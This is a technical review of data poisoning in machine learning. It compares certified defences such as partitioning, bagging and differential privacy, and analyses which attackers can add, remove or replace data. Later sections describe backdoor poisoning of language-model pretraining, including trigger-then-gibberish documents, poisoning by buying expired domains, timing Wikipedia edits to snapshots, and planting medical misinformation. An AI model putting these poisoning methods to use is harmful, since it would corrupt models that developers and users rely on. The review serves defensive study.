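1. A hash function turns each training example into a number that depends on that example alone. The remainder after dividing this number by k determines which of k parts the example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
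2. The trainer fits one model to each part, with fixed random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. To classify a new image, all k models vote and the most popular label wins.

An inserted or deleted example belongs to only one part, so it can affect only one model. Levine and Feizi assume nothing about how a change in its data affects a model, so they allow for the worst case, in which the model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up. Each switch reduces the winner's lead by two. The certificate is therefore half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties.

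Suppose that 50 models, each trained on a separate part of the training data, classify a photograph. 29 vote "cat", 10 vote "dog" and the rest vote for other labels. If nine models switch from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still wins by 20 votes to 19. A tenth switch would make "dog" the winner, so the certificate is 9. An insertion can switch only one vote, but a replacement can switch two, because the old image and the new one may belong to different parts. Four replacements can therefore switch at most eight votes, while five could switch ten. The same certificate covers nine insertions but only four replacements.

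Levine and Feizi also report a figure of nine for CIFAR-10. With 50 parts, their classifier labelled at least half of the test images correctly with a certificate of nine or more. For handwritten digits and 3,000 parts, the figure was 509, which covers 254 replacements. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, state the general rule that when a hash function splits the data, the number of parts an attacker can affect is at most the number of insertions plus deletions plus twice the number of modifications.

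Counting a replacement as two changes means assuming that removing a clean image does as much harm as adding a poisoned one. This is safe but probably too cautious for ordinary networks, since deleting images did much less damage than mislabeling them in the *Datamodels* experiments.

No certificate of this kind can exceed half the number of models. Using more models raises this limit but leaves each model with less data. When Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10 into 250 parts instead of 50, accuracy fell from 70% to 56%, and the median certificate across images fell from nine to five. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, using at most 16 parts. Even if all 16 models agreed, the certificate would cover only eight insertions or four replacements.

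### Label flips that affect one part

A label flip is a replacement, so it counts as two changes in the symmetric difference. Levine and Feizi avoid this double count in a second method, for attackers who can flip labels but can't change the images. It sorts the images by pixel values and assigns them to the parts in turn. The sorting doesn't use labels, so a flipped example stays in its part and affects only one vote. Since the attacker can't have altered the images, each model also learns from all of them, without their labels.

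With 1,200 parts, the first method certified half of the digit images against 448 changes, or 224 label flips, since each flip counted as two changes. The second method certified half against 485 flips. Most of this improvement comes from counting each flip once, which would have raised the first method's result to 448 flips. Levine and Feizi could have counted flips this way in the first method, because its pixel-sum hash ignores the label.

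For CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the certificate rose from four flips to 25, the highest possible with 50 models. Counting each flip once would have raised it only to nine. The rest of the increase came from better models, whose average individual accuracy rose from 56% to 89% once each could learn from every image.

Assigning sorted images to parts in turn works only if the attacker can't insert any. A new image near the start of the list would push every later image into the next part and could change all the votes. If a trainer instead assigned images by their position in a file, overwriting one image would affect one part, but inserting one near the start could affect them all. Under Levine and Feizi's hashing, a replacement counts twice as much against the guarantee as an insertion, but under other schemes an insertion can count for more.

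### Bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an older way to combine models. It trains each model on a small random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once. The models then vote on each prediction. If the attacker changes only a few examples, most samples contain none of them, and the models trained on those samples vote as before.

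Suppose that 75% of all possible samples lead to a vote for the correct label and 25% to a vote for one wrong label, a gap of 0.5. The three operations change the votes in different ways:

- A modification can turn a correct vote into a wrong one. If it does this to 25% of the samples, the vote is tied at 50% each.
- A deletion can eliminate correct votes but can't create wrong ones. The attacker has to eliminate samples that held 50% of the votes, all of them correct, before the two labels tie at 25% each.
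- An insertion creates samples that vote for the wrong label, but these displace correct and wrong votes alike. The vote is tied when a third of the samples contain an inserted example. The other two thirds then supply 50 percentage points of correct votes and about 17 of wrong ones, and the new samples supply the remaining 33.

Let n be the number of clean examples, s the size of each sample and g the vote gap. A sample avoids r modified examples with probability (1 − r/n)^s, because each of its s draws has to miss them. Setting the vote to a tie and solving for the number of changes gives Jia and colleagues' three formulas, apart from small rounding terms:

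- modify: n · (1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/s))
- delete: n · (1 − (1 − g)^(1/s))
- insert: n · ((1 + g)^(1/s) − 1)

The certificate is the largest whole number below the result. For 60,000 training examples and samples of 100, the formulas give:

| Vote gap | Modifications | Insertions | Deletions | Insertions per modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 57 | 63 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 172 | 243 | 414 | 1.4 |
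| 0.9 | 357 | 386 | 1,365 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 414 | 417 | 59,999 | 1.0 |

The defender can tolerate almost twice as many insertions as modifications when the gap is small, but nearly the same number of each when the gap is as large as possible.

Modifying examples can shift the vote more than inserting them because the attacker can choose which votes to replace. Every sample has the same size, so a sample that contains inserted poison replaces an average clean sample. With modification, in the worst case, every sample the attacker affects may be one that had voted correctly. This advantage is large when the vote is close, because an average sample is then nearly as likely to have voted for the wrong label as for the correct one. The advantage disappears when every sample votes correctly. Deleting examples is then harmless, because any samples drawn from the remaining examples would also vote correctly.

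If the attacker can mix the three operations, the certificate is the same as for modifications, which is 172 at a vote gap of 0.5. Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on their general certificate without assumptions about the learning algorithm. The trainer can't train a model on every possible sample, so they estimate the vote gap from a limited number, and the certificate holds only with high confidence. With 1,000 models trained on 100 digits each, bagging classified 91.1% of test digits correctly with a certificate of at least 100 changes of any kind.

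How partitioning compares with bagging depends on whether the attacker inserts examples or replaces them. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report that partitioning certifies correct answers for more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisons and about 34% against 20, compared with less than 40% and 25% for bagging. They acknowledge that bagging's threat model is somewhat more general, but consider the comparison fair because both methods cover insertions. Ten replacements, however, count as 20 changes for partitioning and only 10 for bagging, so the right comparison for replacements is about 34% against something below 40%, which shrinks partitioning's lead and may even reverse it.

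### Neighbouring datasets in differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people whose records appear in a dataset, but it also limits poisoning. A differentially private learner adds random noise, so that a change to one record has little effect on the probability of ending up with any particular model. In its simplest form, the requirement for two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set A of possible models is

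P(model from D is in A) ≤ e^γ · P(model from D′ is in A).

A smaller γ means stronger privacy. (Privacy papers write ε for γ, and usually add a small allowance δ to the right-hand side.)

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turn this into a bound on poisoning. Let J be the attacker's expected cost, for example the squared distance between the trained parameters and the ones the attacker wants. Each step from one dataset to a neighbouring one can reduce J by a factor of at most e^γ, so after b steps

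J after the attack ≥ e^(−bγ) · J before it.

If γ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least seven steps to halve the cost, but 100 steps could reduce it to 0.005% of its original value. The attacks in Ma and colleagues' experiments did less damage than the bound allows.

Ma and colleagues define neighbours as datasets that "differ by one item". Their attacker may alter, add or delete items, and each change counts as one step. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) lists three definitions in common use: neighbours may differ by one added or removed record, by one replaced record, or by either. It also says that work on privacy often glosses over the choice.

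The poisoning bound depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. If neighbours differ by an added or removed record, a replacement takes two steps, and the attacker in the example may need only four replacements to halve the cost. If neighbours differ by a replaced record, the seven steps are seven replacements, but the bound doesn't protect against insertions, because replacing records doesn't change a dataset's size. Ma and colleagues' bound covers everything their attacker can do only if neighbours may differ by either kind of change. In line with the two-step count, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes guarantees for replacement as typically twice as strong as guarantees for adding and removing.

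Most privacy software reports γ for added and removed records. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can overstate the protection against replacement. The usual private training method caps the length of each example's gradient at C, then adds noise to the sum of the gradients. Removing an example changes the sum by at most C, but replacing it with one whose gradient points the opposite way can change the sum by 2C, with no increase in noise. In general, a guarantee of γ for adding and removing implies a weaker guarantee of 2γ for replacement, with a larger δ, although a direct calculation for this training method gives a somewhat better figure.

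Pradhan and colleagues tested this by training 2,500 models, half with a particular record and half with a substitute, and measuring how well an observer could tell the two groups apart. When they retrained the last layer of an image classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the observer did better than the add-or-remove guarantee allows but stayed within the guarantee for replacement. For a network trained from scratch, substituting a record was not enough to exceed the add-or-remove limit, and they had to substitute the gradient itself. Still, a defender who takes γ from a standard library and applies Ma and colleagues' bound to an attacker who replaces records may think the attacker needs about twice as many changes as the guarantee supports.

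### Whether certificates are too pessimistic

A guarantee against the strongest attacker may be a poor estimate of how much harm a weaker one can do. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that certificates can give "overly pessimistic estimates" of what an attacker can do by only adding data to reduce overall accuracy. They write that such attacks can be much weaker than attacks that modify existing examples.

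Their evidence is the gap between what certificates guarantee and what known attacks achieve. On CIFAR-10, an improved partition defence with 500 parts certifies 0% of test images against 250 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the training set size. Yet the best known attack, Lu and colleagues' Gradient Canceling, adds six times as much poison and lowers an ordinary network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. Similarly, on the digits, a partition defence with 1,200 parts certifies nothing at 1% poison, while the same attack at 3% leaves accuracy at about 90%.

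These figures don't isolate the difference between adding and modifying. With 500 models, no certificate can exceed 250, and reaching 250 would require all the models to agree. The digits comparison also uses the largest certificate possible, 600 for 1,200 parts. Certified accuracy would be close to zero at these budgets whether the attacker added or modified examples. Known attacks also show only the minimum damage possible. Suya and colleagues call it speculation that no undiscovered attack could bring accuracy down to 0% at a ratio of 0.5%.

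The argument is more convincing about the assumptions behind the certificates. Partitioning allows for the possibility that one bad example gives the attacker full control of a model. With 500 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 100 images, and an attacker who can only add data has to overcome all 100. Some models would surely resist a single extra image, but the certificate doesn't account for this.

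Standard certificates also overstate how far an attack can lower overall accuracy, whether it adds or replaces examples, because they treat each test image separately, as if the attacker could prepare different poison for each one. But the attacker must use the same poisoned set for all of them. Chen and colleagues correct for this by calculating how many predictions a single attack could change at once. For CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and a budget of five insertions or two replacements, separate certificates leave 2,732 of 10,000 predictions open to change, and the joint calculation reduces this by about a fifth, to 2,146.

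Suya and colleagues study attackers who only add data, and ask which datasets resist them. They tested several attacks on linear classifiers at a poisoning ratio of 3%. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points on telling the digits 1 from 7 or 6 from 9, but by more than 30 points on the Enron email dataset. They explain much of this variation by how far apart the classes are, how widely each class is spread, and how extreme the poisoned examples are allowed to be. Their results describe an attacker who only adds data more realistically than a certificate does, but they don't guarantee any single prediction.

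A guarantee should arguably hold against the stronger attacker, since a defender seldom knows in advance which attacker they will face. Jia and colleagues point out that attackers often broke earlier defences by adapting to them, and that researchers turned to certificates to end this cycle. If a guarantee relies on the unstated assumption that every clean example stays in place, attackers could adapt again by replacing some of them.

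The reply is right for a defender who can't protect the existing data. A defender who can, for instance by checking it against a secure copy before training, doesn't need a guarantee that covers replacement. In the bagging example, such a defender can use the certificate for 243 insertions instead of the one for 172 modifications, an increase of 41%. Papers could serve both defenders by giving a separate figure for each operation, as Jia and colleagues' formulas do.

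### Certifying ordinary training

Partitioning and bagging both require the defender to train many models instead of one. The more recent *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single model without changing its training algorithm. At each training step, it calculates a region guaranteed to contain every set of parameters the attacker could have produced so far. If every set of parameters in the final region gives the same answer for an image, the attack cannot change that answer. The method handles examples that the attacker adds, removes or alters within limits. It also applies to privacy, where the researchers define neighbouring datasets by replacement.

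The calculated region is usually larger than the true one, so the method is sound (its guarantees are always valid) but incomplete (it can fail to certify an answer that is safe). *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding exact robustness is NP-complete even for a linear classifier, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The paper instead gives ways to calculate a lower and an upper bound.

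Sosnin and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on exact certification, accept the cost and solve small cases completely. They write the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. It is a mixed-integer problem, which means that some of its variables must be whole numbers. Each clean example i has a switch z_i, which is 1 if the attacker replaces the example and 0 otherwise, and the switches may add up to no more than the attacker's budget. In simplified form, example i then contributes

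(1 − z_i) · (clean gradient) + z_i · (poison gradient)

to a training step. The first term is the pull that the attacker removes, and the second is the pull that the attacker adds.

A solver searches for stronger attacks while lowering a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the strongest attack found equals that limit, the attack is optimal and the certificate is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, though it may be loose.

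The experiments use linear models and at most 320 training examples. In one, the attacker flips labels in a set of 100 points, and the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the best attack only when the attacker could flip five labels or fewer. This was still an advance at that scale, because the earlier incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy in every setting tested.

Each exact certificate applies to one random seed and one order of the training data. It covers replacements but not insertions, because the method relies on each poisoned example taking the batch position of the clean example it replaces.

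## Who can add data and who can replace it

Many researchers assume that attackers can't reach a defender's existing training data. Xu and colleagues write that an attacker would realistically have "no control on the clean set", although they replace data in their own experiments and leave open how practical replacement is. Lu and colleagues think an attacker is less likely to be able to delete the most important training points without direct access to the victim's infrastructure.

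Assuming that an attacker can only add data is a reasonable default for an outsider who can only send in new material, but some outsiders can also change data that a trainer is about to collect or has already listed for collection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes control over training data as "inserting or modifying training samples". Modifying an example replaces it, so NIST treats replacement as an ordinary ability, though its definition leaves out removal.

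### Clean compared with what?

Suppose someone adds faint noise to their own photograph of a bird and posts it online, where a company later scrapes it. The company never had a clean version, so the attack adds an example without removing one. Researchers often model such an attack as a replacement. For example, they might add noise to 500 of the bird images in CIFAR-10's 50,000-image training set and train a network on the result.

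That training run can represent either attack. If the 500 original bird images belonged to the victim, then n = 50,000, m = 500 and r = 500. If the attacker photographed the birds, the victim's clean set contained only the other 49,500 images, so n = 49,500, m = 500 and r = 0. Both cases produce the same poisoned model. They differ only in the poison ratio (1% or 1.01%) and in the clean model the researcher should use for comparison.

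A consistent rule is to count as clean whatever the model would have trained on without the attack. By this rule, a stranger who posts altered photographs only to poison a model adds data. A photographer who would have posted pictures anyway, but alters them first, replaces data, because the company would otherwise have scraped the unaltered versions.

The rule also applies to hacked sensors. A hacked sensor sends false readings in place of the true ones it would otherwise have sent. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider attacks on industrial equipment, but they model them as adding points to an intact training set. If an attacker hacks 200 of 1,000 sensors, the model trains on 800 true readings and 200 false ones. If a researcher describes this as adding 200 readings to 800, the measured damage leaves out the harm from losing 200 true readings.

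Those lost readings may not be a random sample. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers can realistically poison a large part of such data, because factories buy from a few suppliers and many devices share the same weaknesses. For the same reason, every device of one make might stop sending true readings at once, which could leave the model with no clean data about one part of the factory.

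### What each attacker can do

The table compares seven attackers. Two take part in federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server.

| Attacker | Can add | Can remove | Can replace | Can choose what disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of web pages | New pages | Own pages | Own pages | Only among own pages |
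| Owner of a web address listed in a dataset | An image at a dead address | Images at live addresses | The same images, but not their captions | Among the addresses they control |
| Wiki editor | Text and articles | Text | Text | Among articles open to editing |
| Paid annotator | Usually nothing | Items they may reject | Labels | Among the items assigned to them |
| Insider with write access | Anything | Anything | Anything | Yes |
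| Fake federated participant | Updates | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Compromised federated participant | Nothing extra | That participant's honest updates | The same updates | Among participants the attacker can compromise |

#### People who publish or submit data

The realism argument best fits someone who publishes web pages, because they can put as much poison online as they like but can't replace other people's pages. Adding pages may still be enough to do harm. Fortune (2025) reported on an experiment in which a small number of malicious documents affected language models of every size tested.

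Outsiders who submit data often can't choose the labels. In NIST's malware detection example, an attacker can upload a file to a platform that collects threats, but anti-virus software or another outside method labels the file. NIST calls this clean-label setting a realistic threat model.

When a model learns continuously, an attacker who cannot remove data can partly compensate by choosing when to add it. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) study a classifier that updates after every new example. They let one attacker insert examples anywhere in the stream and restrict another to fixed positions, a limit they consider more realistic because poisoned sources deliver data at particular times.

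Neither attacker can delete anything, but poison at the end of the stream can override what the model learned earlier. Wang and colleagues prove this for a classifier whose only defence is to reject inputs above a certain size. The number of poisoned examples needed to bring the model close to the attacker's target doesn't depend on how many clean examples came before, and getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of extra examples. An attacker restricted to fixed positions may not be able to poison the end of the stream, although Wang and colleagues found that such attackers could still do considerable damage on difficult classification problems.

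#### People who control data that others will download

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that whoever controls a listed address decides what later users receive. Some addresses are on expired domains that are for sale. At 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of roughly 400 million images.

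The buyer can't edit the captions or change which addresses are on the list. But the list is public, so they can search it for useful captions and buy the domains that host the matching images. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They could make a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time by poisoning 1,000 images.

At such a low poison ratio, the fixed size of the dataset barely helps the attacker. But replacing images at listed addresses ensures that the poison reaches anyone who downloads the dataset, whereas a newly published image might never be listed.

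By the rule above, buying an expired domain usually adds an image to the dataset. The domain no longer returns the original image, so without the attack a later user would have received nothing from that address. The poisoned image is a replacement only when compared with what the dataset's makers originally saw. Taking over a working website would be a true replacement. Carlini and colleagues mention that possibility but concentrate on expired domains.

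Editing a wiki is a clearer case of replacement by an outsider. Language-model developers often train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which its operators take on a predictable schedule. If someone edits an article shortly before it is copied, the snapshot can preserve the edit even if moderators reverse it soon after. Carlini and colleagues estimate that attackers could have poisoned at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way, though they expect bans and limits on editing would keep the real figure lower. For other languages, the estimates ranged from under 1% to about 25%.

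An editor with no access to the trainer's infrastructure can choose an article and delete a paragraph from it as easily as insert one. This is the best counterexample to the claim that outsiders can only add data. The unit of counting affects both the size of the attack and whether it is an addition or a replacement. If an editor inserts one false sentence and changes nothing else, the edit counts as one replaced article or one added sentence.

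#### Annotators

An annotator who deliberately mislabels an image replaces a clean example with a poisoned one. If the job includes rejecting blurred or unsuitable images, the annotator can also remove examples. In a 2026 primer on data poisoning, the Israeli think tank INSS warns that a small fraction of malicious annotators could systematically change a model's behaviour. INSS says this fraction could be far below the share of unreliable workers that studies have found on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

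The annotator's main limitation is that somebody else decides which images they see. The relabelling attacks in *Datamodels* often needed only about 35 images, but they had to be specific ones. An annotator who labels a random 1% of the dataset would receive, on average, only 0.35 of any particular 35 images. Other images might work nearly as well, but a single annotator's attack will usually be closer to replacing random images than to replacing the best ones. Giving each image to several annotators and using the majority label would limit the attack further.

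#### Insiders

Anyone who can write to the stored training data can add, remove and replace examples, and can usually study the whole set before deciding which ones to change. Employees may have this access, but INSS also describes attackers who compromise storage systems or the scripts that prepare data for training. Poison that enters during preparation can survive later checks. Deletions at this stage may also look innocent, since these scripts normally discard bad examples.

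INSS counts AI agents as a new kind of insider when companies give them continuous access to internal data. An attacker who took over such an agent could use it to filter or alter the data it collects. Filtering could remove clean examples before anyone had stored or counted them.

An insider may have easier options than poisoning. NIST lists control of the source code and control of the model as separate abilities. Someone who can edit the finished model has little need to calculate which training images to delete. Chosen replacement is a more natural threat from people who can edit the data but not the code or the model, such as a data engineer, a storage contractor or a company that sells datasets.

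#### Fake and compromised participants

In federated learning, an attacker can register fake participants or take over real ones. Suppose 100 hospitals train a model together and the server averages their updates equally. Ten fake hospitals would supply 10 of 110 updates, or 9.1%. Ten compromised hospitals would supply 10 of 100, and the server would also lose their honest updates. To supply half of the updates, the attacker would need 100 fake hospitals or 50 compromised ones.

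Creating fake accounts may still take less effort than compromising real participants if registration is easy. If the server uses a fixed number of participants in each round, the fake accounts will also displace some honest participants at random. Compromising real participants gives the attacker more choice over which data to remove. For example, if only one hospital treats children, taking it over would remove all the children's scans from the model's training data.

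The distinction between adding and replacing matters much less if the server accepts updates of any size. One large enough update can move the average by any amount, whether it is added to the honest updates or replaces one of them. NIST classes this attack as model control because the participant sends changes to the model itself.

### What is known about real attacks

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. They looked for one by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. When they compared how the images looked, they found only one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. Its new owner was a speculator whose server returned an advertisement in place of every image. The advertisement had replaced clean data, apparently by accident.

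"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a search for poisoned domains, using signs that included changed images and a new owner. It found no match in LAION-400M, although about 183 million of the dataset's 408 million images had changed by August 2022. The search couldn't have found poison that was already online when the images were first collected, since neither the images nor the owner would have changed afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks that only add data, which are the easiest kind for an outsider.

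More recently, in April 2026, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents recorded *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), about a covert industry that injects false data and backdoors into large AI models. The summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, lists misinformation and disrupted markets among the harms. It doesn't mention deleting existing data, so the industry most likely adds data rather than replaces it.

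The summary doesn't explain how the false data reached the models. INSS points out that false documents can also mislead a system that looks up information while answering a question, even if no model has trained on them. Some of the harm in the Chinese case could have happened this way.

### Does class balance justify replacing?

Xu and colleagues suggest that replacing data has the advantage of keeping the classes balanced. That is a good reason to replace data in an experiment, but it doesn't show that a real attacker could overwrite training data.

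An attacker who adds 500 poisoned bird images to CIFAR-10 could keep the classes balanced by also adding 500 ordinary photographs to each of the other nine classes, or 4,500 in total. The training set would then contain 55,000 images, and the poison share would be 0.91% instead of 1%.

The trainer may also balance the classes by randomly drawing 5,000 of the 5,500 birds. Because the draw has a fixed size, it has almost the same effect as randomly replacing about 455 clean birds. An experiment that replaces images at random can therefore be a fair model of an attacker who can only add them, if the trainer balances the classes and the researcher reduces the number of poisoned images by about 9%. This doesn't hold for experiments where the attacker chooses which images to replace, because the trainer's random draw doesn't favour the attacker.

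### Matching defences to attackers

#### Later changes

Storing a cryptographic hash of each example defends against changes to data that a trainer has already collected or listed. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of the datasets they had studied, six of the datasets began to include hashes of the images. Three newer datasets that the researchers checked still had none.

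Strict checking can discard many usable images. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A user who discarded every mismatch would lose them all to guard against a far smaller number of poisoned images. Fingerprints that tolerate small edits would keep more images, but attackers can design poisoned images to match them.

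Hash checks also don't stop the owner of a listed address from removing data. If they alter an image, the check will reject it, and the example will disappear from the training set. That is safer than accepting the altered image, but it can still do harm, since Barash and colleagues' attacks worked by deletion alone.

A hash can't reveal poison that was already in a file when the hash was recorded, because the file will still match it. NIST therefore suggests cleaning a dataset before protecting it with records of its origin and integrity. Even the release date may be too late to record the first hashes. COYO-700M, a list of about 700 million images, took nearly a year to collect. On the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

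#### Additions

A trainer can guard against additions by limiting how much data comes from each source. With a limit of ten images per account, an attacker needs at least 50 accounts to add 500 images. For web data, Carlini and colleagues suggest a related rule of trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. Both rules make the attack harder, but someone who can create enough accounts or websites can still carry it out.

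One early filter described by NIST tests each new training example and rejects it if training on it makes the model less accurate. Such filters work best when the poisoned examples are numerous or unusual, and they may miss a small number of carefully disguised ones.

A defence that filters training data can give an attacker who can only add data some power to remove it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that attackers may try to make a defence reject clean points as well as accept poisoned ones. In some of their regression experiments, the defended model performed worse than an undefended one.

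Carlini and colleagues estimate that holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day before release, instead of five minutes, would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. They would let only trusted moderators make corrections during that time, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete clean text.

#### Removals

Counts and audit logs can expose missing data. Suppose an insider deletes 500 plane images from CIFAR-10's training set and inserts 500 poisoned bird images. The total is still 50,000, but a count by class shows 4,500 planes and 5,500 birds. If the insider inserts poisoned planes instead, the class counts don't change either. The defender then has to compare every file with a stored list of hashes or look for the deletions in the audit log.

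Both checks fail if the insider can rewrite the list and the log. A defender can guard against this by keeping digitally signed copies of both somewhere the insider can't reach. Carlini and colleagues propose publishing such records for web datasets, so that outsiders can notice if a maintainer, or someone who has taken over the maintainer's account, gives different users different data.

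## Poisoning language-model training data

Developers usually decide in advance how much text to use in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker's documents replace clean text if the developer keeps to that total, but add to it if the developer trains on everything collected, which makes the training run longer.

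### About 250 documents, whatever the model's size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

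The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in all the models by the end of training.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden any weakening of the attack by the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues partly tested this possibility by training the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text. At each size, quadrupling the clean text had little effect on the attack.

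The researchers scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data, but don't say whether the documents replaced clean text or made the training run longer. The difference hardly matters at this scale, because the 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If an attacker added them to a collection of 260 billion tokens and the developer then drew 260 billion tokens at random, the draw would leave out an average of 0.7 poisoned tokens. Replacing clean text, with the collection kept at 260 billion tokens, would therefore give the attacker only 0.7 more poisoned tokens on average.

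Attackers probably wouldn't gain much by choosing which documents to remove, either. The clean text that most directly counteracts this backdoor has normal writing after the trigger, and there is probably almost none of it if the attacker invents an unusual trigger. The rest of the clean text seems to do little to prevent the backdoor, since the largest models trained on over 20 times as much of it as the smallest and still learned the backdoor.

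In a smaller experiment, poisoned text replaced clean text. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied how many of the 1,024 sequences in each batch were poisoned. The poisoned sequences switched from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had seen. Each was slightly less effective when batches contained more of them, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data.

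### Budgets stated as percentages

Earlier studies had usually set the attacker's budget as a percentage of the data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a poisoning budget of 0.1%. They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless chatbots, to see which of four attacks would survive. Three did: making the model produce gibberish, making it repeat its private instructions, and making it favour chosen products or false facts. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive.

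Zhang and colleagues inserted the poison at random positions, but they don't say whether the 100 billion tokens include it. They argue that poisoning 0.1% of the training data is realistic because attackers could edit Wikipedia, which would replace text. They estimate that such edits could reach 0.27% of the training data.

The gibberish attack also worked with smaller budgets, down to 0.001%. Converting the budgets to tokens shows how closely the two studies agree. The last column gives the average number of poisoned tokens lost if the attacker adds text and the developer then draws a fixed amount of text.

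| Gibberish attack | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Poison share | Result | Poisoned tokens lost in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | Works | 100,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 billion | 1 million | 0.001% | Works | 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 billion | 100,000 | 0.0001% | No clear lasting effect | 0.1 |
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Works | 15 |
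| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Works | 0.7 |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 168,000 | 0.00006% | Fails | 0.1 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attack starts to work somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens, and in Souly and colleagues' between 168,000 and 420,000. The comparison is rough because only Zhang and colleagues required the backdoor to survive later training. Still, a fixed budget of 0.1% of the training data would greatly overstate what an attacker needs against a large model. For 260 billion training tokens, that budget would be 260 million poisoned tokens, about 620 times the 420,000 that were enough.

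A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber, Yang and colleagues also gives the amount of poison as a percentage. They put false medical information into the Pile, a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data made harmful medical answers significantly more likely. Its account describes the attack as both corrupting data and injecting misinformation, while AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes it as "implanting" misinformation. The wording doesn't show whether the false text replaced genuine text. As with the backdoors, keeping the dataset's size fixed would make almost no difference at 0.001%.

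The choice of what to remove could matter more for misinformation than for backdoors, because a false claim about a drug competes with every accurate article about that drug, while a backdoor with an invented trigger has no such competition. If a dataset contains 1,000 accurate articles on a rare disease, an attacker who could overwrite 500 of them would control half of the articles on that disease while changing a negligible share of the whole dataset. Adding 500 articles would give the attacker only a third. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors with triggers, so their finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant may not hold for misinformation.

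### Damage to the model's ordinary writing

An attacker may also want to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how this damage grows with the amount of poisoned data. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with dialogues in which the assistant answered in gibberish or switched to French, then measured perplexity on clean text.

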